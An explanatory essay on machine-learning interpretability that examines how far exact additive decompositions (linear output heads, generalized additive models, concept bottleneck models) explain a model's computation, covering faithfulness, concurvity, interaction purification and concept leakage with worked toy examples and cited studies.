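# Exact decomposition at one layer and faithful explanation of the whole computation

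## What an exact decomposition says and what a faithful explanation must say

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a score for each possible output. It does this through a long chain of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training rather than from a programmer. Usually nobody knows what the intermediate numbers represent, even when the network works well. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to find out.

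Some researchers build networks in which a person can read at least the last step. Each output score is a sum of terms, each belonging to a named concept. If the terms add up to the score with no approximation, they form an exact decomposition of it. The earlier steps are usually as hard to read as those in any other network, so it is unclear how much of the network's behavior the sum explains.

### The backbone and the output head

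Most networks split naturally into two parts. The backbone, b, takes the input x and computes a vector b(x), a list of numbers. The output head, g, turns that vector into scores, so the whole model computes g(b(x)). Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, split image and text classifiers this way, into a "deep feature extractor" and a linear "decision layer". In the 50-layer image classifier they studied, the head is only one layer and the backbone is the rest.

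Language models have the same structure. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, keeps a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each position in the text, and each layer updates it. As *RomanLens* (2025) explains in its background section, the model then multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix to get one logit, or raw score, for each item in the vocabulary. Logits can be any positive or negative number, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

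A head of this kind is linear. Write c₁ to cₙ for the numbers it receives and w₁ to wₙ for its weights for one particular output. Then

logit = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + constant

and each product is one contribution. A small example, with made-up numbers and with concepts borrowed from Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, is an image classifier whose head scores the label "cherry" like this:

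logit for "cherry" = 2 × red + 1 × round − 1.5

Given a photo of a cherry in a bowl, the backbone outputs 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "round". These concept activations are the model's estimates of how strongly each concept is present. Their contributions are 1.8 and 0.8, and adding these to the constant gives a logit of 1.1.

The contributions always add up to the logit because the head computes the logit by adding them. Listing them only restates that calculation. They would still add up if the backbone were untrained and had random weights, so the exact sum is not evidence about the backbone.

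Exactness also does not make the terms meaningful. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a linear model can be understood part by part only if its inputs are interpretable, and the coordinates of an ordinary hidden state are not. Concept bottleneck models deal with this by training the backbone to output labeled concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model with named concepts and a leftover term for whatever the concepts miss. The leftover term keeps the sum exact however large it is, even if it accounts for nearly the whole logit.

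The size of a contribution also depends on the baseline. "Red" contributes 1.8 relative to a photo where "red" is zero. If the average photo has "red" at 0.5 and is used as the baseline instead, "red" contributes only 0.8, the constant rises to −0.5, and the total is still 1.1.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the faithfulness of an explanation as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give extreme examples of explanations that have only one of these properties. A copy of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. Asking people how they would decide and presenting their answer as the model's reasoning would produce a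 very convincing explanation that has nothing to do with the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the highlights show whether the model is right, but the highlights don't reflect how the model makes its predictions.

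Researchers have not settled what a network's "true reasoning process" is. According to Lyu and colleagues, the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and researchers tend to define it through whatever test they run. Lyu and colleagues also argue that two models can always give the same outputs and still reason differently, which many of those tests assume is impossible. Their counterexample, which seems decisive, is that different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list by different steps.

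*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from philosophical accounts of scientific explanation and separates two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioral faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the model's activations at each layer, over some distribution of data. Comparing every layer matters for the cherry classifier because its sum matches the model at the last layer but provides no values to compare at the others.

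A more practical criterion is whether the explanation predicts what happens under interventions, meaning deliberate changes to an input or to a quantity inside the model. Madsen and colleagues turn this into two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The change in the logit that the explanation implies differs from the change one observes by no more than a stated tolerance.
- **Validity.** The intervention puts the model in a kind of state that its training covered. A classifier that sees a black rectangle where a bowl used to be may be reacting to the rectangle.

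Under this definition, an explanation is faithful only for a given set of interventions. The definition also makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg had urged, because they expect that no explanation will be strictly faithful. They add that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified, so a model with an exact sum built in must pass the same tests as other models.

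### One sum, two backbones

Suppose two backbones, A and B, both feed the cherry head. Backbone A computes "red" from the fruit, while B computes it from the bowl underneath because it learned in training that fruit in bowls is usually red. On the original photo, both output 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "round", and "round" stays at 0.8 throughout.

| Change | "Red" with A | Logit with A | "Red" with B | Logit with B |
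|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Remove the bowl | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Put a green plum in the bowl instead | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Set "red" to 0 inside the model | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |

People who ask for an explanation of the 1.1 might want to know any of three things.

They might want to know which concepts moved this logit. The sum gives a complete answer: with either backbone, "red" added 1.8 and "round" added 0.8. It also implies that switching "red" off inside the model will lower the logit by 1.8, and the last row of the table confirms this for both backbones. For interventions on the concept activations, the sum is faithful with no error.

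They might instead want to know why "red" was active. Here the sum has nothing to offer, since 0.9 is one of the numbers it starts from. The answer is the fruit for A and the bowl for B. *FaCT* (2025), on an image classifier with a concept layer, keeps this matter apart from the previous one. It traces a concept's activation back to the input pixels in one calculation and the concept's contribution to a particular logit in another, because a logit need not rely on every part of the image equally. (In its experiments the two kinds of picture looked much the same.)

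Or they might want to know what the model would do on a changed input. Someone who has only the sum cannot tell whether removing the bowl would leave the logit at 1.1 or lower it to −0.5. If the training photos always show cherries in bowls, they cannot tell from the accuracy figures either.

Carrying the exact accounting further back, by dividing the 0.9 among the pixels, could well show the bowl lighting up under B. But in general we could not use the result to predict how the model will respond to a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem to this effect. It studies methods that divide a model's output among its input features. A method is complete if the shares sum exactly to the output minus the model's average output on some baseline inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, are complete.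 They also satisfy a second condition, linearity, which means that where features do not interact, each gets the share it would get alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user of any method with both properties cannot in general do better than random guessing at how the output responds when a feature changes. This is because a reasonably flexible class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, contains many pairs that share an attribution on a given input but behave arbitrarily differently around it. Backbones A and B are a toy example, with the attribution at the concept layer. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network might behave better, though failures also occurred in experiments on eight standard datasets.

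The theorem does not apply to linear models. The last row of the table was correct because the head is linear in the concepts, so a concept's contribution there predicts the effect of deleting it. But the model as a whole is not linear in the pixels. For questions about changed inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many changed inputs, which here means removing the bowl from the image and checking the output.

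A readable head can still help people predict what a model will do. Wong and colleagues replaced the usual head of an image classifier, which draws on 2,048 features, with one that uses only 20 to 30 per class. They then showed people five of the features for an unnamed class, with the weights and with pictures of what activates each feature, and asked which of three new images fitted the class best. People picked the image that the model itself scored highest in 63% of trials, compared with 36% with the ordinary head and 33% by chance. However, they relied heavily on the pictures, which partly explain why a feature is active. Without the pictures, they would have had only weights on unnamed features, which give no basis for choosing an image.

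### Three meanings of "local"

People often call an exact sum at the last layer a "local" explanation. The word has at least three meanings in this literature, and the cherry sum is local in only some of them.

"Local" can mean local to one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain a prediction by making many altered copies of the input, running the model on them, and fitting a small linear model that gives the closest copies the most weight. They require the linear model to match the original model near that input, and they note that a match there does not imply a match elsewhere. The formula for the cherry head holds for every photo, with the same weights, so it is not local in this sense. Only the values 1.8 and 0.8 are specific to this photo.

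"Local" can also mean confined to one layer, and the cherry formula is entirely local in that sense. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) discusses this limit for attention weights, the proportions in which a network mixes information from different positions in a text. The weights describe a single point in the computation, and by then the vectors may already contain information from other words. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that if one cuts a model into the wrong parts, the description of each part can be correct while the whole remains unexplained.

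The remaining meaning concerns where a concept lies in the input. Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as a smallest set of input features that is enough to determine it. For "red" in the cherry photo, that would be pixels of the fruit. A backbone respects locality if changes outside the region do not change the concept's activation, and backbone B does not meet this condition.

Backbones like B exist outside toy examples. Raman and colleagues blacked out parts of photos given to a model trained to recognize bird species through concepts such as tail color. Hiding the body part that a concept refers to changed the model's prediction of that concept by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one photo, hiding the tail did not change the predicted tail color, apparently because the model was inferring it from the head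 and body. Black patches may not meet the validity condition, but filling the hidden areas with an average color gave similar results. On photos of everyday scenes the difference was larger, 0.144 against 0.095.

Head and tail colors go together in nature, which might explain the result with bird photos, so Raman and colleagues also built artificial images of squares and triangles in which no shape carries any clue about another. Seven-layer backbones learned the concepts perfectly, but changes outside a concept's region, chosen to do the most damage, could still shift its activation by more than 0.9. The changed images may be unlike anything from training, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary use than the bird photos are. It does show that a backbone can predict the concepts perfectly even when its output depends on the wrong parts of the image.

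### The question

The cherry sum takes 0.9 and 0.8 as given. These are frozen quantities, meaning that the model computes them from the input but the explanation holds them fixed. Many kinds of model contain exact sums, which may freeze the concept activations, the weights of the sum itself, or the attention pattern. Madsen and colleagues state that their guarantee covers specified attributions and does not make the entire model understandable. How much does an exact sum explain about what a model does if the network that sets the frozen quantities stays opaque?

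## Generalized additive models: an exact sum over the whole model

A generalized additive model, or GAM, predicts an outcome by adding up one term for each input. The inputs are measured quantities, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, and the sum covers the whole computation from these inputs to the output. Because no frozen, opaque backbone processes the inputs first, GAMs are useful for seeing how much an exact sum can explain on its own.

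### The formula and how to read it

For inputs x₁ to xₙ the formula is

g(expected output) = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a shape function, which takes the value of one input and returns that input's contribution. The function can bend or jump. If every shape function is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear or logistic regression. The cherry head has this form, except that its inputs come from a backbone. The link function, g, sets the scale on which the terms add. For a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is usually the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no", and the sum is a logit.

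As Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) recount in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, statisticians fitted the first GAMs in the 1980s with splines, which are smooth curves. Their algorithm cycles repeatedly through the inputs, refitting each shape function to the error that the others leave. Later researchers built each shape function from many small decision trees, which can follow sudden jumps in the data. Researchers also often subtract each function's average over the training data and add it to the constant, so that a contribution of zero is average for that input.

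Now suppose that one input changes from a to b and the others stay as they are. The other terms cancel, which leaves

change in the sum = f(b) − f(a)

The other inputs do not appear in this expression, so if the curve for age is at 0 for age 70 and at 0.35 for age 86, changing a record from 70 to 86 adds 0.35 to the log-odds for every patient, including patients who were not in the training data. Someone who knows only that age adds 0.35 for one 86-year-old cannot calculate this change, because they do not know the contribution at age 70. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete attributions in general have this weakness. The plot avoids it by showing the contribution at every age.

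The effect is constant only on the scale of the sum. Adding 0.35 to the sum raises a patient's risk from 10% to 14%, but from 50% to 59%. With three or more possible outcomes, the curves can be more misleading, because adding the same curve to every outcome's sum leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) gives toy examples in which the three curves all rise, all fall or oscillate, while the probability of one outcome rises and the probabilities of the other two fall.

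### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Neural networks were the most accurate models tested. A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than the others.

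The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate to below the average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home, without the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive.

The neural networks had presumably learned the same thing. The researchers could have fixed that, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients, but nobody could tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive care, and the networks would recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but as a single weight that people could see and change.

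Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained GAMs on one of the project's datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and describes each by 46 features from their history, a physical examination, laboratory tests and a chest X-ray. The final model had a term for each feature and ten more for pairs of features, and the pair terms can be drawn as heat maps. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352, measuring AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Logistic regression scored 0.843, random forests 0.846, a GAM without pairs 0.854 and the GAM with pairs 0.857. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so using a readable model lowered AUC little, if at all.

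Like every earlier model, the GAM learned that asthma lowers risk, and the plot of the asthma term showed this clearly. Caruana and colleagues say the term can be deleted or redrawn by hand so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The plots also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, possibly because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers wanted to investigate before editing those terms. The heart rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120, where the dataset contained no values. Whoever compiled the data had apparently recorded normal rates as zero.

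Although the asthma term explains the model faithfully, it is a dangerous guide to pneumonia. It correctly predicts what the model will do if someone changes "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record, but not what asthma does to a patient who stays at home. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting any of the curves as causal, and note that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves of the features correlated with it.

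Because of the same correlations, deleting the asthma term may not fully repair the model. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 features, and their terms could carry part of the asthma pattern.

### Neural additive models

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) gave each input its own small neural network, trained the networks together and added up their outputs. Each network takes in a single number, so one can plot its output over the whole range of input values. The plot shows everything the network does, even though its weights are as hard to interpret as those of any other neural network.

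Neural additive models predicted deaths in intensive care almost as well as an unrestricted deep network, with AUCs of 0.830 and 0.832 respectively. On California house prices, the additive model's error was about 14% larger than the deep network's, probably because a purely additive model has to give a longitude the same contribution at every latitude.

Recent variants either restrict the additive model further or relax it. *BAM* (2026) restricts the shape functions to compact formulas, on the grounds that free-form curves can be hard to interpret even when fully visible. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) gives each feature several networks and mixes them with a gate that uses the other features. This lets the model capture patterns that depend on context, but a feature's contribution then depends on the rest of the record, so a single curve no longer describes it in every case. A regularization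 term controls how far the model departs from additivity.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) fitted GAMs to ten datasets with a range of algorithms. Four algorithms were almost equally accurate, with average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of one another, but their curves often disagreed. One dataset, COMPAS, records whether 6,172 defendants in a Florida county reoffended. A spline GAM showed a strong effect of race on predicted reoffending. A tree-based GAM that chose the most informative feature at each step showed almost no effect of race, and was slightly more accurate. Predicted risk also rose steeply with the length of a defendant's stay in jail in the spline model, but length of stay had no effect in a GAM that penalizes changes in the curve.

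Each of these curves describes its own model exactly, but the models differ, partly because every fitting method favors certain shapes. To test this, Chang and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with outcomes generated from known curves. Methods did best when the true curves had the shapes they favor, and tree-based methods produced a sudden change in risk at a blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth. In the real data, such changes may well be genuine, since doctors use 175, 200 and 225 as thresholds for stronger treatment.

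The models can also differ because of concurvity, which means that a transformation of one input nearly equals some combination of transformations of the others. Take the extreme case of two inputs that are equal in every record. The sums

2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 100x₁ − 98x₂

then give identical predictions on all the data, and training has no reason to prefer one of them. With curves instead of straight lines, if h₁(x₁) equals h₂(x₂) throughout the data, one can add any multiple of h₁ to the first shape function and subtract the same multiple of h₂ from the second.

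The three sums are still different models. Raising x₁ by 1 while holding x₂ fixed increases the output by 2, 1 or 100, depending on the model, and the plots predict this correctly. But no record in the data has unequal x₁ and x₂, so the behavior that the plots faithfully describe is arbitrary, and the intervention fails the validity condition that Madsen and colleagues set.

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) showed this with real data in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*. They trained 60 neural additive models on California house prices, changing only the random starting weights. The importance of correlated features, such as latitude and longitude, varied widely from model to model. The contributions of a district's population and its number of households were large but mostly cancelled each other out, so anyone who looked at only one of the two curves would have greatly overestimated that feature's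 importance.

As a remedy, they penalize the average correlation between pairs of contributions during training. In the housing models, this made the importances more consistent and removed most of the cancelling, but the error rose by about 10%. When two inputs are identical, however, the penalty makes the model use only one of them, and which one depends on the starting weights.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In one synthetic example, the penalty removed the linear correlation between two inputs' contributions but left a nonlinear dependence, so neither input's own effect could be read from the model. In another example, only three of seven inputs acted directly on the outcome. A model with the right three had an error of 0.528, and a model that replaced one of them with a stand-in had an error of 0.539, so accuracy alone would be a weak basis for choosing between them.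 They would rather show experts several good models than one. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) offers a way to do this by approximating the whole set of near-optimal models. For one intensive-care dataset, it plots 100 versions of the curves, drawn from models whose loss is within about 1% of the best. Many follow the same general trend but differ in the details, so the reader can at least see that the trend is more trustworthy than the details.

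According to *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), no amount of data can separate two terms if one input is a function of the other in the whole population. If the two terms are confused only because their curves are flexible enough to coincide on the training examples, a larger sample may separate them, but more flexible curves need more data. This is a drawback for neural additive models, whose main attraction is their flexibility.

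Concurvity also matters when someone repairs a model by deleting a term. Agarwal and colleagues propose keeping race as an input while training on the COMPAS data and removing its term afterwards, because a model trained without race would probably learn the same bias through correlated features. Their reasoning seems right, but the deletion works fully only if the race term holds the whole effect after training. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs, particularly those that cycle through all the features, partly because these models spread effects across many features and so make a possible bias visible. A model that uses few features can look unbiased on race while relying on a feature such as zip code.

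### One model with several exact sums

With pair terms, a fixed model can be written as an exact sum in more than one way. Suppose a model adds 1 point to a patient's risk score if the patient has both a fever and low blood pressure, and nothing otherwise. Here are three ways to write it, with made-up numbers. Each cell lists the constant, the fever term, the blood pressure term and the pair term, in that order.

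| Patient | Sum A | Sum B | Sum C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 | 0 |
| Low pressure only | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 | 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 | 0 |
| Both | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 | 1 |

According to sum A, fever alone has no effect on the score, and the two conditions make each other worse. According to sum B, fever adds a full point, and the two conditions partly offset each other. These readings contradict each other, but both sums give the same score for every possible patient, so no experiment on the model's inputs could show that one is right and the other wrong. This problem differs from concurvity, where changing one input alone would distinguish the models.

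Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), who use a similar example in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose a rule for choosing. A pair term should contain only what the single-input terms cannot express. To get there from sum A, write its pair term as a table with a row for each fever status and a column for each blood pressure status:

1. The rows are (0, 0) without fever and (0, 1) with fever. Their averages are 0 and 0.5. Subtract each average from its row and add it to the fever term. The rows become (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5).
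2. The column averages are now −0.25 and 0.25. Move these to the blood pressure term. The rows become (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), and every row and column averages zero.
3. The fever term is now 0 or 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Move that average to the constant.

The result is sum C, and starting from sum B gives the same result. This process, which Lengerich and colleagues call purification, doesn't change the model's outputs. They prove that their algorithm converges on the unique decomposition for any model that is a step function of its inputs, such as a set of trees.

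Purification can substantially change a model's terms. In a tree model of California house prices, the raw pair term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this peak and traced it to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. Fitting the single-input terms before the pairs, as Caruana's team did, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a model of intensive care deaths fitted this way, purification noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure related to kidney function. The pneumonia model has at least three pair terms that include blood urea nitrogen, so its published curve for that measure may also differ from the purified one.

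The rule also depends on the assumed distribution of the data. The averages above treat all four kinds of patient as equally common. If the two conditions are independent and only 10% of patients have low blood pressure, the gap between the fever term's two values shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. Lengerich and colleagues found that the choice of distribution considerably changed the size of effects in the COMPAS data. They regard the true distribution as the correct one, though it is seldom known. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) states the same dependence and uses the observed data.

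Newer work tries to train models that are already in the unique form. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, build each term from small functions that average zero by construction. Their single-input terms were more stable than those of ordinary neural additive models on all nine datasets. On synthetic data with known terms, their models scored 0.94 to 1.00 at ranking the real terms as more important than the absent ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. Neural additive models with pairwise terms scored 0.31 to 0.38, which is worse than guessing. *SCAN* (2026), a method for models with interactions among many inputs, still purifies its fitted terms after training because they "cannot be used directly for interpretation".

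Even a purified curve, unlike a curve in a plain GAM, does not by itself give the change in the score when its input changes. In sum C, the fever term differs by 0.5 between patients with and without fever, but giving a patient a fever changes the score by 1 if their blood pressure is low and by 0 if it is not. To predict the change, you have to add the pair term, which is easy with two inputs but gets harder as terms involve more inputs.

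### When a network supplies the inputs

Agarwal and colleagues, who share Lipton's view that the inputs must be interpretable, suggest using additive models on features that a deep network has learned from images or speech. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) do something similar with tabular data in *XNNTab*. A network computes nonlinear features, a sparse autoencoder (a second network, trained to rewrite a vector as a few active components) splits them into components, and the researchers assign a concept to each one. They call the resulting predictions intrinsically interpretable.

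In such a model the sum becomes

constant + f₁(b₁(x)) + f₂(b₂(x)) + …

where b₁, b₂ and so on are the features that the backbone computes from the whole input x. As with the cherry head, the sum predicts what happens if one sets a feature by hand, but not what a change to the input will do. A plot of b₁ would help, but a color photograph of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 120,000 numbers, so the trick that makes neural additive models readable, running each network on every value it could receive, is out of the question.

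Feature names are also less reliable when a backbone computes the features. Doctors could recognize the asthma term as a mistake because "asthma" meant what the hospital had written in the record, independently of the model. Suppose instead that a backbone computed an "asthma" feature from doctors' notes, and that the feature also responded to mentions of intensive care. The term would again lower the predicted risk, but it would be unclear whether asthma was responsible, and flipping the term's sign could make the model worse. Concept bottleneck models are an attempt to keep such names accurate.

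## Concept bottleneck models: an exact last step on learned concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, the backbone outputs one number for each concept on a fixed list, and the output head receives only those numbers. People choose the concepts and label them in the training data. For example, if a radiologist has recorded a bone spur on an X-ray, training raises the "bone spur" number for that X-ray. With a linear head, every output score is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, as in the cherry classifier.

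### Design and training

Researchers had built systems that predict concepts before the answer since at least 2009, but neural networks trained to predict the answer directly from the input soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) with a simple method that works on any network. It resizes one layer to hold one number per concept and adds a penalty for wrong concepts during training.

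"Concept Bottleneck Models" tests such models on two tasks. One was grading arthritis severity in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was identifying bird species in 11,788 photos, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing color and beak shape. The bird model has a linear head, so its species scores are exact sums. The main knee model's head is a small three-layer network, so its output is not such a sum.

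Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

1. In independent training, the backbone learns to predict the concept labels, and the head separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The head first receives the backbone's estimates when the model is in use.
2. In sequential training, the backbone learns the concepts in the same way, and the head then learns from the backbone's estimates.
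3. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimizing the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts.

The number λ sets how heavily the training loss penalizes wrong concepts. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network with an unusually narrow layer. Joint training lets errors in the answer change the learned concepts. If the backbone and head are trained independently, the head can't learn the peculiarities of the backbone's concept estimates.

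The bottleneck models lost little accuracy. On the knee X-rays, the sequential and joint models had a typical error of 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the joint model misidentified 20% of photos and the other two misidentified 24%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. All three bird models got only about 3% of concept labels wrong.

A person can also correct the model while it is in use. If the radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she changes that activation and the head recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this with the true labels from the datasets. Correcting two concepts per knee cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, presumably because its head had learned from true values. In a joint knee model with λ at only 0.01, corrections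 made the grades slightly worse. Corrections also helped less when the knee model had a linear head, the kind that makes the grade an exact sum, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

### The case that the concepts are the explanation

Koh and colleagues argue that the prediction depends on the input only through the concepts, so changing a concept shows how it affects the prediction. This allows explanations such as "if the model did not think the joint space was too narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis". They add that such an explanation is about the model's estimate of the joint space, not the knee. For example, swelling may help a model predict arthritis even if causing swelling in a patient would not cause arthritis.

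This is correct as a claim about the head, and with a linear head one can calculate the effect of each change in advance. But the explanation applies to the X-ray only if the "joint space" activation also tracks the joint space. Koh and colleagues estimate how well it does by checking how often the model predicts the concept correctly on new data. They concede in a footnote that a model relying on spurious correlations can pass this check if the new data contain the same correlations.

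Some evidence also suggests that using concepts makes a network less dependent on such correlations. In one experiment, researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared against one kind of background during training and a different kind during testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. This is probably because many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds and the background is a poor clue to it.

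High concept accuracy can hide two kinds of failure. First, the activation may carry information that the concept's name leaves out, as when "black wings" is slightly higher for crows than for other birds with black wings. Second, the network may compute the correct activation from the wrong part of the image, as when it infers black wings from a black head. Either failure can happen without the other. For example, a network might compute "black wings" from the wings alone, but the exact value might still vary with a feather pattern that reveals the species.

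### Leakage

Researchers call the first kind of failure leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took handwritten digits, half of them odd and none of them 4s or 5s, and trained a bottleneck model to tell odd from even. Its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct value of both is "no" for every image, so a head that used only those correct values would be right half the time, but the model was right 69% of the time.

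The activations in this model are "soft", meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1. Such a value reflects how far an image lies from the network's boundary between 4s and everything else, and some digits lie closer to that boundary than others. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the same effect as a projection of the data onto a few directions, which preserves some of the data's structure. In the digit experiment, both activations correlated strongly with the direction in which the images vary most, and that direction alone can distinguish odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

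To see what this does to an exact sum, suppose that "is a 4" is 0.20 for an image of a 9 and 0.01 for an image of a 0 (the numbers are made up). Both values correctly mean "no". A linear head that computes

score for "odd" = 20 × "is a 4" − 2

gives the 9 a score of 2 and the 0 a score of −1.8, and so classifies both correctly. The arithmetic is exact, but anyone who goes by the label will conclude that the 9 counts as odd because it is a 4.

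Mahinpei and colleagues trained this model sequentially, so the backbone learned its concepts before any training on the odd-or-even task. Joint training makes leakage worse because it rewards the backbone for leaking. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee models with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a model that received the true value of that concept.

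| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with the tenth concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, one activation predicted the grade nearly as well as all ten together, though the concept it was named after predicts the grade poorly. That activation must have carried most of the model's information about the knee. The independent models' results stayed close to those for true concept values, as expected, since their heads were trained only on true values.

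Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the task was to tell whether at least two of three unrelated numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A joint model still reached an AUC of 0.999, while a network given the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875. The joint model's two concept activations had also encoded information about the third number. The researchers added an unlabeled activation to carry the missing concept, but it did not do so reliably. In a separate test on digits, making the activations uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

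*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) turns these observations into a definition based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An activation leaks if it has more mutual information with the correct answer, or with another concept, than the true concept label has. The paper gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumor's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training may encode information about the spread in the "grade" activation. A doctor who then corrects the grade would unknowingly overwrite that information too.

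### Ways to limit leakage

The obvious remedy is to round each activation to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. These "hard" concepts would prevent the odd-and-even trick, since 0.20 and 0.01 both become 0. Parisini and colleagues hold that hard concepts cannot leak information when training is independent. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident about hard concepts in general. They found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, captured a surprising amount of information about the digits.

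The two positions are compatible if how the head is trained matters as much as the rounding. Even after rounding, ten yes-or-no values can distinguish 1,024 groups of images, so a head trained on the backbone's outputs could still exploit systematic mistakes in them. A head trained on true concept labels can't learn to do this because its training data doesn't contain those mistakes.

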